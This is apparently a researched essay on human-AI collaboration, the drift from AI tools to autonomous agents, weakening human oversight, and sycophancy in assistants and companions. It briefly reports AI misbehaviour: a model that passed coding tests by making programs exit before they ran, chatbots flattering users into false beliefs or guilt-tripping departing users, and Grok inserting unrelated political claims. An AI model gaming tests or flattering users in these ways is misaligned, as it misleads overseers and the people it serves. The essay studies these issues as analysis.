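People may get more out of an AI by conversing with it than by receiving one-way advice. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analyzed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and a small Llama model alone got 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 points, above GPT-4o's own score, and that working with even the weak Llama model raised them by 16.

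They also analyzed an older experiment in which people saw an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't reply. Those people achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain available to someone who always knew whose answer to trust. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without it. In the chat experiment, people improved even on questions the model couldn't answer alone. Some were consistently better at this than others, particularly those who were good at inferring what the model knew. They weren't always the best at solving problems alone. But both models were more than two years old by the time of publication, and people have much less to add when a model gets nearly everything right.

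Medical trials show that people can easily fail to use a good model's advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it could have done much better by copying its answers.

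Medical students gained far more in a trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026). Their top-ranked diagnosis was right 77.5% of the time with a model and 32.4% without, but we can't tell from this comparison whether students with a model did better than the model would have alone. How the advice is presented also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians who got a model's standard answer or its list of possible diagnoses did only slightly better than those without advice, and both differences could have been due to chance.

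Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, studied both whether people had an AI model and how they used it. Students and other adults in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three, but each entered their own forecasts. The questions came from Polymarket, where people bet real money on future events. Afterward, Ming sorted those with AI into three groups. *Automators* adopted the model's answer, *validators* used it to check a guess they had already made, and *cyborgs* reasoned back and forth with it. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 25.

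| | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four models alone, on average | | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's own odds | | 3.5 |

The cyborgs beat the other groups of people and did slightly better than the best models alone, which scored 4.6. The cyborgs' average was slightly worse than the market's 3.5, though Ming writes that they "matched or exceeded" it. All the people with AI averaged about 13.5, barely better than people without it and much worse than the models. An employer who gave a whole office access to AI would probably get results closer to this average than to the cyborgs' score.

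This was a pilot study, and nine people in shared teams are weak evidence. The cyborgs' lead over the models wasn't statistically significant, so it could be chance. Ming didn't assign the styles at random, and the cyborgs were more curious and humbler about what they knew, so they might have done well with another style. A separate group used a model that only asked questions instead of giving answers. The share of cyborgs rose from 21% to 30%, but users rated their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

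### Choosing experiments

AI research is one of the fields whose timing Kulveit and Hadshar cared about most. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of it, the ability to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It used eight open-ended problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. A person or model described each experiment in words, and the same AI programmer carried out all of them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

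Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. A model's score is the computing the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the computing the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, so it typically needed less than half as much computing as the expert. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

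The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. The strongest began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. Neither the models nor the experts submitted anything that Jaffe and Sherburn's AI grader rated as a real invention.

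TasteVal didn't let its experts use AI to design or interpret experiments, so it had no teams of people and AI and can't show whether the cyborg period is over. Its cost figures can still be used for the budget test. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, mostly for pay at $119 an hour. With $1,000, someone could buy three attempts by Opus 5.5 and have $154 left, enough for about 78 minutes of an expert's time. The full $1,000 would buy about eight hours of an expert's time, roughly a tenth of a typical human attempt.

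The $154 could pay for 78 minutes of an expert's time or for the model to think longer between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think longer, its cost rose by 53% and its efficiency by about 38%, though the efficiency gain could be chance. If Opus 5.5 responded the same way, the extra thinking would cost about $149 for one attempt. To be worth hiring instead, the expert would have to improve efficiency by more than the extra thinking would. They might do so by telling the model to measure the noise first, but then anyone could put that advice in the model's instructions and never pay for it again. If experts charged ten times as much, $154 would buy less than eight minutes, and probably none of it should be spent on them. So this narrow task seems to have left the cyborg period by the commenter's definition, or to be close to leaving it.

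An expert's help is easier to justify when experiments are expensive. A week of an expert's time at the same rate costs $4,760. If a laboratory spends $1 million on computing, that week pays for itself by making the computing 0.5% more efficient. People could therefore remain worth paying in the largest projects even after their share of the budget has become tiny.

Real research is also less clearly defined than these tasks. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models, and Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop could be due to chance, and the comparison with the experts is unfair to the model because they had seen the scoring method. TasteVal gave everyone the problem to solve, whereas researchers usually have to decide which problems are worth solving.

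*La Agente Óptima* (2026) reports a different result in chemistry. It compared a series of experiments directed by people with one directed by an AI agent. After each series had used €98 of materials, the people had reached a yield of 63.9% and the agent 58.8%. But the agent's total cost was about €203, including the model, while the figures for the human-directed series don't seem to include anyone's pay. The people would have done better for the same money only if their work up to that point cost less than about €105, which would pay for perhaps two or three hours of a chemist's time.

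### An unwelcome order?

Kulveit and Hadshar hoped that alignment research would speed up before the rest of AI research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found that models were still poor at judging proposals for alignment research. They showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimated that a human expert would reach 77%. Together with TasteVal, this might suggest that AI is overtaking people at improving AI sooner than at making it safe.

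The two tests aren't directly comparable, though. TasteVal measures results, while TASTE counts the researchers' preferences as correct, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points when it disagreed with them. Some alignment research also consists of experiments with a clear score. For example, one of TasteVal's eight problems was to make a model resist hostile prompts. That kind of safety work may speed up along with the rest of AI research, but people may be needed for longer to choose which safety problems to work on.

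## Do assistants tend to become autonomous agents?

An employer who finds that a person no longer improves an AI's work has a reason to let the AI work alone. Caution, the law, and many people's enjoyment of their jobs are reasons to keep a person involved. Researchers were debating which reasons would prevail long before anyone could buy an AI agent, and enough time has now passed to check several of their premises.

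### Software that only advises

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organization that worked on AI risk. His example was Google Maps, which shows drivers the best route and lets them decide whether to follow it. He described agents and tools as both calculating which action would score highest on some measure, but an agent then takes that action, while a tool shows it to the user along with its likely effects and the alternatives. He thought people worried about powerful AI had neglected an obvious and safer design, since nearly all software already worked like a tool.

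His proposal assumes that developers can keep planning separate from acting, and that a person can judge the plan. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute questioned the second assumption. A driver can take in a route at a glance, but a plan for a new drug might have thousands of consequences. The program would have to identify the ones people care about before it could summarize them usefully.

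When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it only wrote text. He was therefore right that very general software could start out as a tool. But keeping planning separate from acting turned out to be hard. Four months later, a developer released Auto-GPT, a program that prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 for the next step toward a goal, carried it out and fed the result back to the model. Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops, but it showed that anyone with access to a model could turn it from a tool into an agent with a fairly simple program.

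The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four designs for AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). An *oracle* answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and waits for the next one. A *sovereign* pursues long-range aims under an open-ended mandate. A *tool* is software that isn't designed to pursue goals. Bostrom doubted that a very powerful tool would be safe, because software that searches a huge range of possible solutions for the one that scores best may find one that nobody intended, and the search may come to involve planning. He thought it might be better to build an agent deliberately than to risk creating one by accident.

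Bostrom was writing about systems far more capable than people, so his main claims remain untested. But a weaker version of the problem with searching has appeared. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that learned during training to pass coding tests by making the program exit before the tests ran.

Bostrom also thought that genies and sovereigns differed less than they seemed to, and products so far support this view. Most current agents are genies, which finish a job and wait for the next one. Meta's Muse is a little like a sovereign because it makes unprompted suggestions, and Meta achieved this by adding features to an assistant.

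### Why agents might win

Even if tools are safer, competition could eliminate them. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gave two arguments for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), one about economics and one about intelligence.

The economic argument for autonomy is that a tool has to wait for a person, who is slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. A trading program that asked for approval before every order would lose to one that didn't. As the software improves, the person accounts for a growing share of the delay and the cost, so a firm gains more by removing the person.

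The argument about intelligence is that a system that can act can also choose what to read, which experiment to run and which possibilities to think about for longer. Those choices improve its performance, even on tasks that seem to need only an answer. For example, a program that can look things up and test its own code will usually give better answers than one that must answer immediately from what it already contains. On this view, people who wanted only good advice would still end up with an agent.

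For several years the second argument looked weak. Gwern expected the strongest systems to learn by trial and error, through *reinforcement learning*, but GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT got most of their ability from predicting text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Developers soon trained similar models to search the web and run programs. They added agency later than Gwern's argument suggests, to systems that were already general, but it did make those systems better.

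The economic argument depends on how much buyers care about speed compared with everything else a person provides. Two pieces of evidence count somewhat against the argument. Anthropic found a "deployment overhang", in which users gave its agent less autonomy than it could probably have handled. And according to VentureBeat, Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said at a company event that the excitement about business agents in 2025 had been "mostly premature" and that many trials had never reached regular use. Jensen had a reason to disparage the old approach, since she was about to present a new product as the solution, but companies seldom volunteer that their customers' projects failed.

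### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that very capable AI need not take the form of a single agent. It could instead be "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with bounded time and resources. For example, a translation service translates a document and stops. It has no use for more computers or influence, because its task is limited to that document.

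Drexler's main premise was that developing AI is itself a set of such tasks. One service could propose a design, another train it and a third test it. AI could then improve AI very quickly without any system that rewrites itself or has plans for the world. A collection of these services could be as capable as a superintelligent agent, because it could produce a new service for any new task. Drexler expected people to build agents too, as services with limited goals, but didn't think they needed an all-purpose agent.

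The usual objection to Drexler's proposal applies Gwern's argument to a whole collection of systems. Someone or something has to divide the work among bounded services, pass information between them and combine the results. A person would do this slowly, and an AI that did it would look a lot like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

The record since 2019 is mixed. Drexler expected specialized systems, but developers found that one model trained on nearly everything could translate, program and give advice. Companies do sell that model's work in bounded pieces, though. A session has a budget and an end, and a large job often goes to several copies of the model with separate instructions. But Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work have grown. Even if both are bounded, a service that runs for a month has far more opportunity than one that runs for a minute to do something its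 user would have stopped.

### The case for stopping short

Two papers from 2025 argue that developers should stop short of building fully autonomous agents, regardless of market demand. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and twelve colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would give probabilities instead of committing to a single explanation. Bengio and his colleagues want to train the system to explain what it observes because they think training an AI to imitate people or win their approval can give it goals of its own, including self-preservation.

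A Scientist AI is closer to Bostrom's oracle than to Karnofsky's tool, but Bengio and colleagues suggest it could also act as a guardrail for an agent. Before each of the agent's actions, it would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm and block it if the probability exceeded a threshold. This partly answers Gwern, since a Scientist AI would not have to compete with agents if companies could buy both.

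Someone could still turn a Scientist AI into an agent, as Auto-GPT did with GPT-4, by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then performing that action. The guardrail also has to predict consequences about as well as the agent does, or it could miss harmful actions. The proposal probably works best for a company or government that wants to keep its own system safe, but it does much less about a competitor that isn't trying to do the same.

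Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risk to people rises as they give an AI agent more control. Their scale starts with a model whose output doesn't affect what a program does next and ends with one that writes and runs new code by itself. They looked at values such as safety, privacy and accuracy at each level, and concluded that the benefits of the highest level don't justify its risks, though they didn't object to less autonomous agents.

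The paper's definition of full autonomy makes its advice hard to apply. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, and whether that counts as full autonomy depends on the limits placed on them. Those limits have loosened, for instance when Anthropic made automatic mode the default in Claude Code. The risk also seems to depend at least as much on what an agent can reach as on how freely it works. An agent with no human checks inside a sealed test environment may be safer than a closely supervised one with a company's bank details, but only if the limits hold once people stop watching.

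### What Claude's users do

If assistants tend to become agents, usage data should show people delegating more. The longest series of such data comes from Anthropic, which has sorted conversations with Claude into augmentation and automation since February 2025. Augmentation includes learning something, revising a draft with Claude over several rounds and asking it for feedback. Automation includes giving Claude a task and taking the result, or sending the result back with a short instruction such as "make this email more casual."

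The first report classified 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. Later editions give 56% and 41% for the same period and leave the rest unclassified.

| Period | Augmentation, Claude.ai | Automation, Claude.ai | Automation, business interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | Still the majority |
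| February 2026 | 53% | | Sharply lower |

In August 2025 automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai, the chat website, but by November it had fallen behind again. Anthropic (2026) suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, had encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. It still thought the underlying trend was toward automation, because automation's share was 4 points higher in November than in January. That is weak evidence, since the share had risen twice as much between January and August. From January 2025 to February 2026, augmentation fell by only 3 points.

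The last column covers the *application programming interface* (API), through which companies' software calls the model without anybody typing into a chat window. When Anthropic first measured business use of the API in 2025, 77% of it was automation. The trade site PPC Land reports that the share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but attributes this to a change in how Anthropic classified the work, so we can't tell from the February figure whether businesses delegated less.

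The chat figures could also stay level while people delegate more overall. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that coding tasks were moving from collaborative use on Claude.ai to more automated use through the API. In an invented example, 90 of every 100 sessions are chats, 45% of them automated, and the other 10 use an agent product where 80% are automated, so 48.5% of all sessions are automated. If half of all sessions later use the agent product and the automated share within each product stays the same, the overall share rises to 62.5%.

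Some shift toward autonomous agents is probably happening, given how much more people delegate in Claude Code than in chat. Anthropic also found that over seven months, the share of their time Claude Code users spent debugging nearly halved, while they spent more on having the agent run code, analyze data and write documents from start to finish. But the main text of the June 2026 Economic Index gives no overall split between augmentation and automation, so the size of the shift is unknown. The shift is also concentrated in software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

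Outside researchers have also analyzed the chat data. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18%. That second share was 59% for slide decks and 53% for converting documents between formats, where mistakes are easy to catch.

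People also got more involved as the stakes rose. The average conversation had 6.5 turns for tasks with no lasting consequences and 12.4 for those where a mistake could do severe, irreversible harm. The share of users who took Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. Some of the extra turns may only reflect longer tasks, but the fall in unchanged use is harder to explain that way.

Shao and colleagues put 18% of conversations in their autonomous groups, whereas Anthropic had counted 45% on the same website as automated a few months earlier. People's habits can't have changed that much in that time, so the measured share of automation depends mostly on how it is defined. Anthropic's scheme counts a user who asks for a translation and accepts it as automating. Shao and colleagues ask who is driving the interaction, and in that case it may well be the user.

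Both studies also rely on a model to label the conversations. Shao and colleagues tested each label on ten public conversations. The model at first agreed with people 56% of the time, so the researchers rewrote its instructions until it agreed on all ten. Because they used the same ten conversations to fix the instructions, the perfect agreement is weak evidence that the model labeled the other quarter of a million correctly. The data come from Anthropic, cover only its customers, and exclude Claude Code and Cowork, where people delegate most. The survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming isn't limited to one company's customers, but it may miss what agents do alone.

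People who chat with an assistant seem to delegate about as much as they did in early 2025. The shift toward agents comes mainly from people moving their work to different products.

### Human attention as the bottleneck

Anthropic's study of its own staff offers the most detailed explanation of why people might keep delegating more once they use agents. For August 2026, Wilmers and colleagues reported six agent hours for every employee hour, counting only agents that employees direct themselves. The ratio would be higher if it included agents running on their own. Those agents were included in the March count, when agents' hours first exceeded people's, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026).

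Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at the company waiting for a person. The same arithmetic that limited Licklider's partnership applies here. At this point a better model saves little time unless it also needs less supervision. If the model worked twice as fast, a 100-minute session would take 90 minutes, and if it worked instantly, the session would still take 80. If it instead worked at the same speed but stopped for a person half as often, the session would take 60 minutes.

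An idle agent costs the company almost nothing, so this doesn't prove that the company is losing much. An employee with five agents may leave four of them idle on purpose, and some of the waiting may happen while the employee is at lunch. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

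The volume of output is a more serious problem. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees, reading 250 words a minute, would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. Hochstein lists the results by department.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
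| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer reading full-time would get through less than a tenth of what the agents produce. Engineers don't need to read every line, since much of the output is intermediate work and tests can check some of the rest. But somebody has to decide what to skip, and the agents aren't much help because they raise minor and serious problems with equal urgency. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger.

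Employees have responded with more automation. They have set up agents that sort other agents' requests or review their output, and have introduced performance reviews for agents. The study calls this "meta-work", and its share of employees' sessions with Claude rose from 10% to 22% in a year. Each of these measures saves attention by putting another AI between the person and the work. An employee who is only trying to keep up with messages can make the agents slightly more autonomous every week without anyone deciding that they should be autonomous.

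Anthropic called its own position "privileged" in an earlier study of its engineers, partly because they get new tools early. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says that researchers quoted by the Guardian also questioned the motives behind the October study, which came out shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic has an obvious interest in showing that its product does a lot of work, but less interest in reporting that its employees can't read what the product writes, so that finding may be easier to believe.

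The bottleneck has appeared at other companies too. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers and trucking companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that some of these companies had moved staff to tasks that were too slow to keep up with the AI, such as reviewing code and making strategic decisions. Anthropic's researchers chose the companies for variety, so the results don't show how common this is.

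*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that one of the 58 companies also automated the checking, using an agent to check documents against its approval rules. The company then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Only two of the 58 companies described anyone losing a job because AI had eliminated the position, but two-thirds said they were hiring less. A company can therefore remove people from a process without dismissing anyone, and with little debate, because the people it would have hired aren't there to object.

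Fewer junior hires may also mean fewer capable supervisors later. At another of the companies, managers decided they could do without junior analysts because executives could now query the company's databases with AI. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing such queries. At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, while hiring managers put more emphasis on judgment. But the company tripled in size over the past year. If its technical staff grew as fast, it employs about twice as many junior technical workers as before, even though their share of that staff fell from 21% to 14%.

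### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

An employer might accept all this as long as a person still checks the important decisions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this safeguard weakens with use. Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the 2025 paper against full autonomy, and here they explain why partial autonomy may not last.

Their argument begins with the user's job, which is to pursue a goal and supervise an agent at the same time. The user has to judge each request as an expert would while keeping track of a long plan. Information arrives faster than anyone can read it, and most requests are harmless, so people begin to approve them without much thought. They also take shortcuts. Experienced programmers tend to trust that an agent will follow its plan, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

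Supervisors also get worse at supervising over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare cases where the machine fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think this applies to agents, and they add that, unlike Bainbridge's industrial machines, models are trained on human feedback. If tired people approve bad work and their approvals enter the training data, the next model may learn to produce work that tired people approve.

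The first part of this argument has good support, including Anthropic's own figures on approvals. The evidence for lasting decline is weaker, since much of it comes from older kinds of automation, chatbot users, and programmers' accounts of their own experience. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present it only as a possibility. It would also depend on developers using approvals without filtering them, and developers have good reasons to filter them.

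Their remedies include interfaces that make people stop and think at important moments, rotating supervisors before they tire, and having staff regularly do the work themselves. All of these require more human attention, which is scarce in companies with many agents. Deliberate pauses would be practical only if they were rare. Some evidence suggests that people respond well to rare, meaningful questions. Claude Code's users rejected its plans far more often than its permission requests, so asking about plans and dropping most of the small requests might improve oversight and save time.

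### What keeps people involved

The cost of errors is probably the strongest force keeping assistants from becoming autonomous. Suppose a person paid $60 an hour takes six minutes to review a piece of an agent's work, so each review costs $6. The agent errs 1% of the time, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. Review then prevents an error in 0.8% of cases, so it is worth paying for if an error costs more than $750 on average. If a better model errs only 0.1% of the time, the threshold rises to $7,500.

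By this reasoning, as models improve, people will leave low-stakes tasks first and may never leave the highest-stakes ones. That fits what Shao and colleagues found about slide decks and high-stakes work. It also suggests that the threshold for involving a person will keep rising, so a task that involves a person today may not with the next model, even if the task is the same.

Long tasks are an exception for now, because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios in January 2026 (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*) that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction more valuable on those tasks. The models have improved a great deal since then.

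Liability adds to the cost of an error, because a company usually can't pass the blame to its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sums could be far larger for an agent that signs contracts or moves money. Liability gives a company a reason to avoid costly mistakes, but human review is only one way to do that. If an automated check caught more errors than a tired reviewer, liability would be a reason to replace the reviewer. Some laws also require human oversight, including the European Union's AI Act, which requires it to be effective for high-risk systems. But a company could nominally comply with such a rule by using a reviewer who approves everything.

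In spring 2026 Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users and asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped for some form of collaboration, with meaningful work and careers that still mattered. Just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. The respondents were far from typical workers: about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees.

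The two hopes are compatible as long as people can choose which tasks to keep. Employees often can't, and their employers may see tasks as tedious that the employees consider the point of the job. Some of the experts in the 58 companies resisted AI projects imposed by management, and because these projects often needed their knowledge, they had some power to slow them down. They may lose that power once the agent has learned what they know. Users may not resist delegating these tasks for long either. Those who already delegated the most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay, their job security and the meaning of their work.

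## What can go wrong with assistants and companions?

An assistant that never acts on its own can still do harm by influencing what its user believes, feels or decides. This can happen even when the assistant does what the user wants, because people who want comfort or agreement usually like getting it. The same risk is more obvious with companions, and the two forms overlap. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

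### Four parties to every conversation

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) tried to work out the risks of capable assistants before most people had one. Most of the 57 authors worked at Google. One of them was Morris, whose table of risks the group developed much further. Their "assistants" carry out plans for a user, so the analysis also covers agents.

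Gabriel and colleagues consider four parties when judging whether an AI is aligned: the AI, the user, the developer and society. This is broader than the description people often give of an aligned AI, as one that does what its user or designer wants. On their account, an assistant can fail in eight ways.

| Who gains | Who loses | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | The user | It manipulates the user to serve its own goals |
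| The AI | Society | It manipulates users in a way that spreads misinformation |
| The user | Society | It helps the user dominate other people |
| The developer | The user | It manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals |
| The developer | Society | It earns money while weakening valuable institutions |
| Society | The user | It limits the user's freedom too much for a collective goal |
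| Nobody | The user | It breaks in a way that hurts the user |
| Nobody | Society | It treats people unfairly to no one's benefit |

The imbalances in the first six rows count as misalignment only if they are disproportionate, since an assistant is supposed to favor its user to some extent. Gabriel and colleagues want societies to decide what is proportionate through fair public deliberation. For now, developers make many of these decisions in private.

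The paper also warned about human-like features. Fluent speech and personalization make an assistant more useful, but they also make its user easier to influence, especially if the assistant pretends to have feelings. Gabriel and colleagues thought that the usual standard for a good chatbot, "helpful, honest and harmless", gave too little guidance on conflicts within one person, such as wanting something that is bad for their long-term health. They also criticized developers for mostly testing models and seldom studying how months of use affected people.

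Some of the warnings soon came true. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six companion apps replied when a simulated user said goodbye. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and others ignored the goodbye. Relatives and others have sued after the deaths of young users, though a lawsuit doesn't prove that a chatbot was to blame. There is no good evidence that the AI in any of these cases manipulated its user for goals of its own (the first row of the table).

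### How approval becomes flattery

To build an assistant, developers first train a language model to predict text. People then compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one, and a second model, the *preference model*, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the developers train the language model to give answers that the preference model scores highly. Companies now use other training signals too, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues say in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that human feedback still plays a central role.

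This process can turn a slight human bias into a habit in the assistant. Suppose that when two answers are equally accurate, people pick the more flattering one 55% of the time. The preference model will then score flattery slightly higher, and an assistant that only maximized the score would flatter almost every time. Developers usually limit how far training moves the assistant from its earlier behavior, so the real effect is smaller but in the same direction.

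People seem to prefer AIs that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people chat briefly with three unlabeled AIs: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

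In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical model. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers 9% higher.

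Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. All the posts were ones where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The forum may sometimes be too harsh, but it probably didn't misjudge half of these posts.

Skeptical users may also be at risk. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a perfectly rational user who updates their beliefs after each reply. A flattering chatbot could still make this user nearly certain of something false. This could happen even when the chatbot could not invent facts, presumably because it could still choose which true ones to mention. It could also happen when the user knew the chatbot might be flattering them.

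Such spirals have happened, but nobody knows how common they are. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of 19 people. About half involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but *DelusionEval* (2026) replayed parts of similar conversations to current chatbots and found the same kinds of behavior. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them might have shown these signs without a chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

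### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, looked for related problems in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They searched for conversations that might take control away from users by distorting their picture of reality, replacing their moral judgment, or replacing their own actions in matters that express their values, such as writing a message to end a relationship.

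Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

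The false beliefs usually began with a suspicion the user brought. Claude endorsed it with words like "CONFIRMED" or "smoking gun", and the user built on that. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave these risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so training on such ratings could make the problem worse. Even a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

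The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users seemed to regret something they had done at Claude's suggestion, such as sending a message it had drafted. A typical comment was "it wasn't me." These figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

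Another Claude model did the rating. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations that users rated, risky ones became more common during 2025. They couldn't tell whether this was because the models had changed or because different people had started leaving ratings.

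### How human-like cues become attachment

A chatbot that jokes, mentions its feelings and asks about people's day encourages them to treat it like a friend. They feel understood and tell it more, which can make its replies seem more personal. They may soon bring it problems they would otherwise have taken to another person.

Kirk and colleagues tested this by varying how strongly a model encouraged users to form a relationship with it. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this behavior, then added or subtracted different amounts of that pattern to produce five versions, from cold and formal to extremely warm. The 2,028 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

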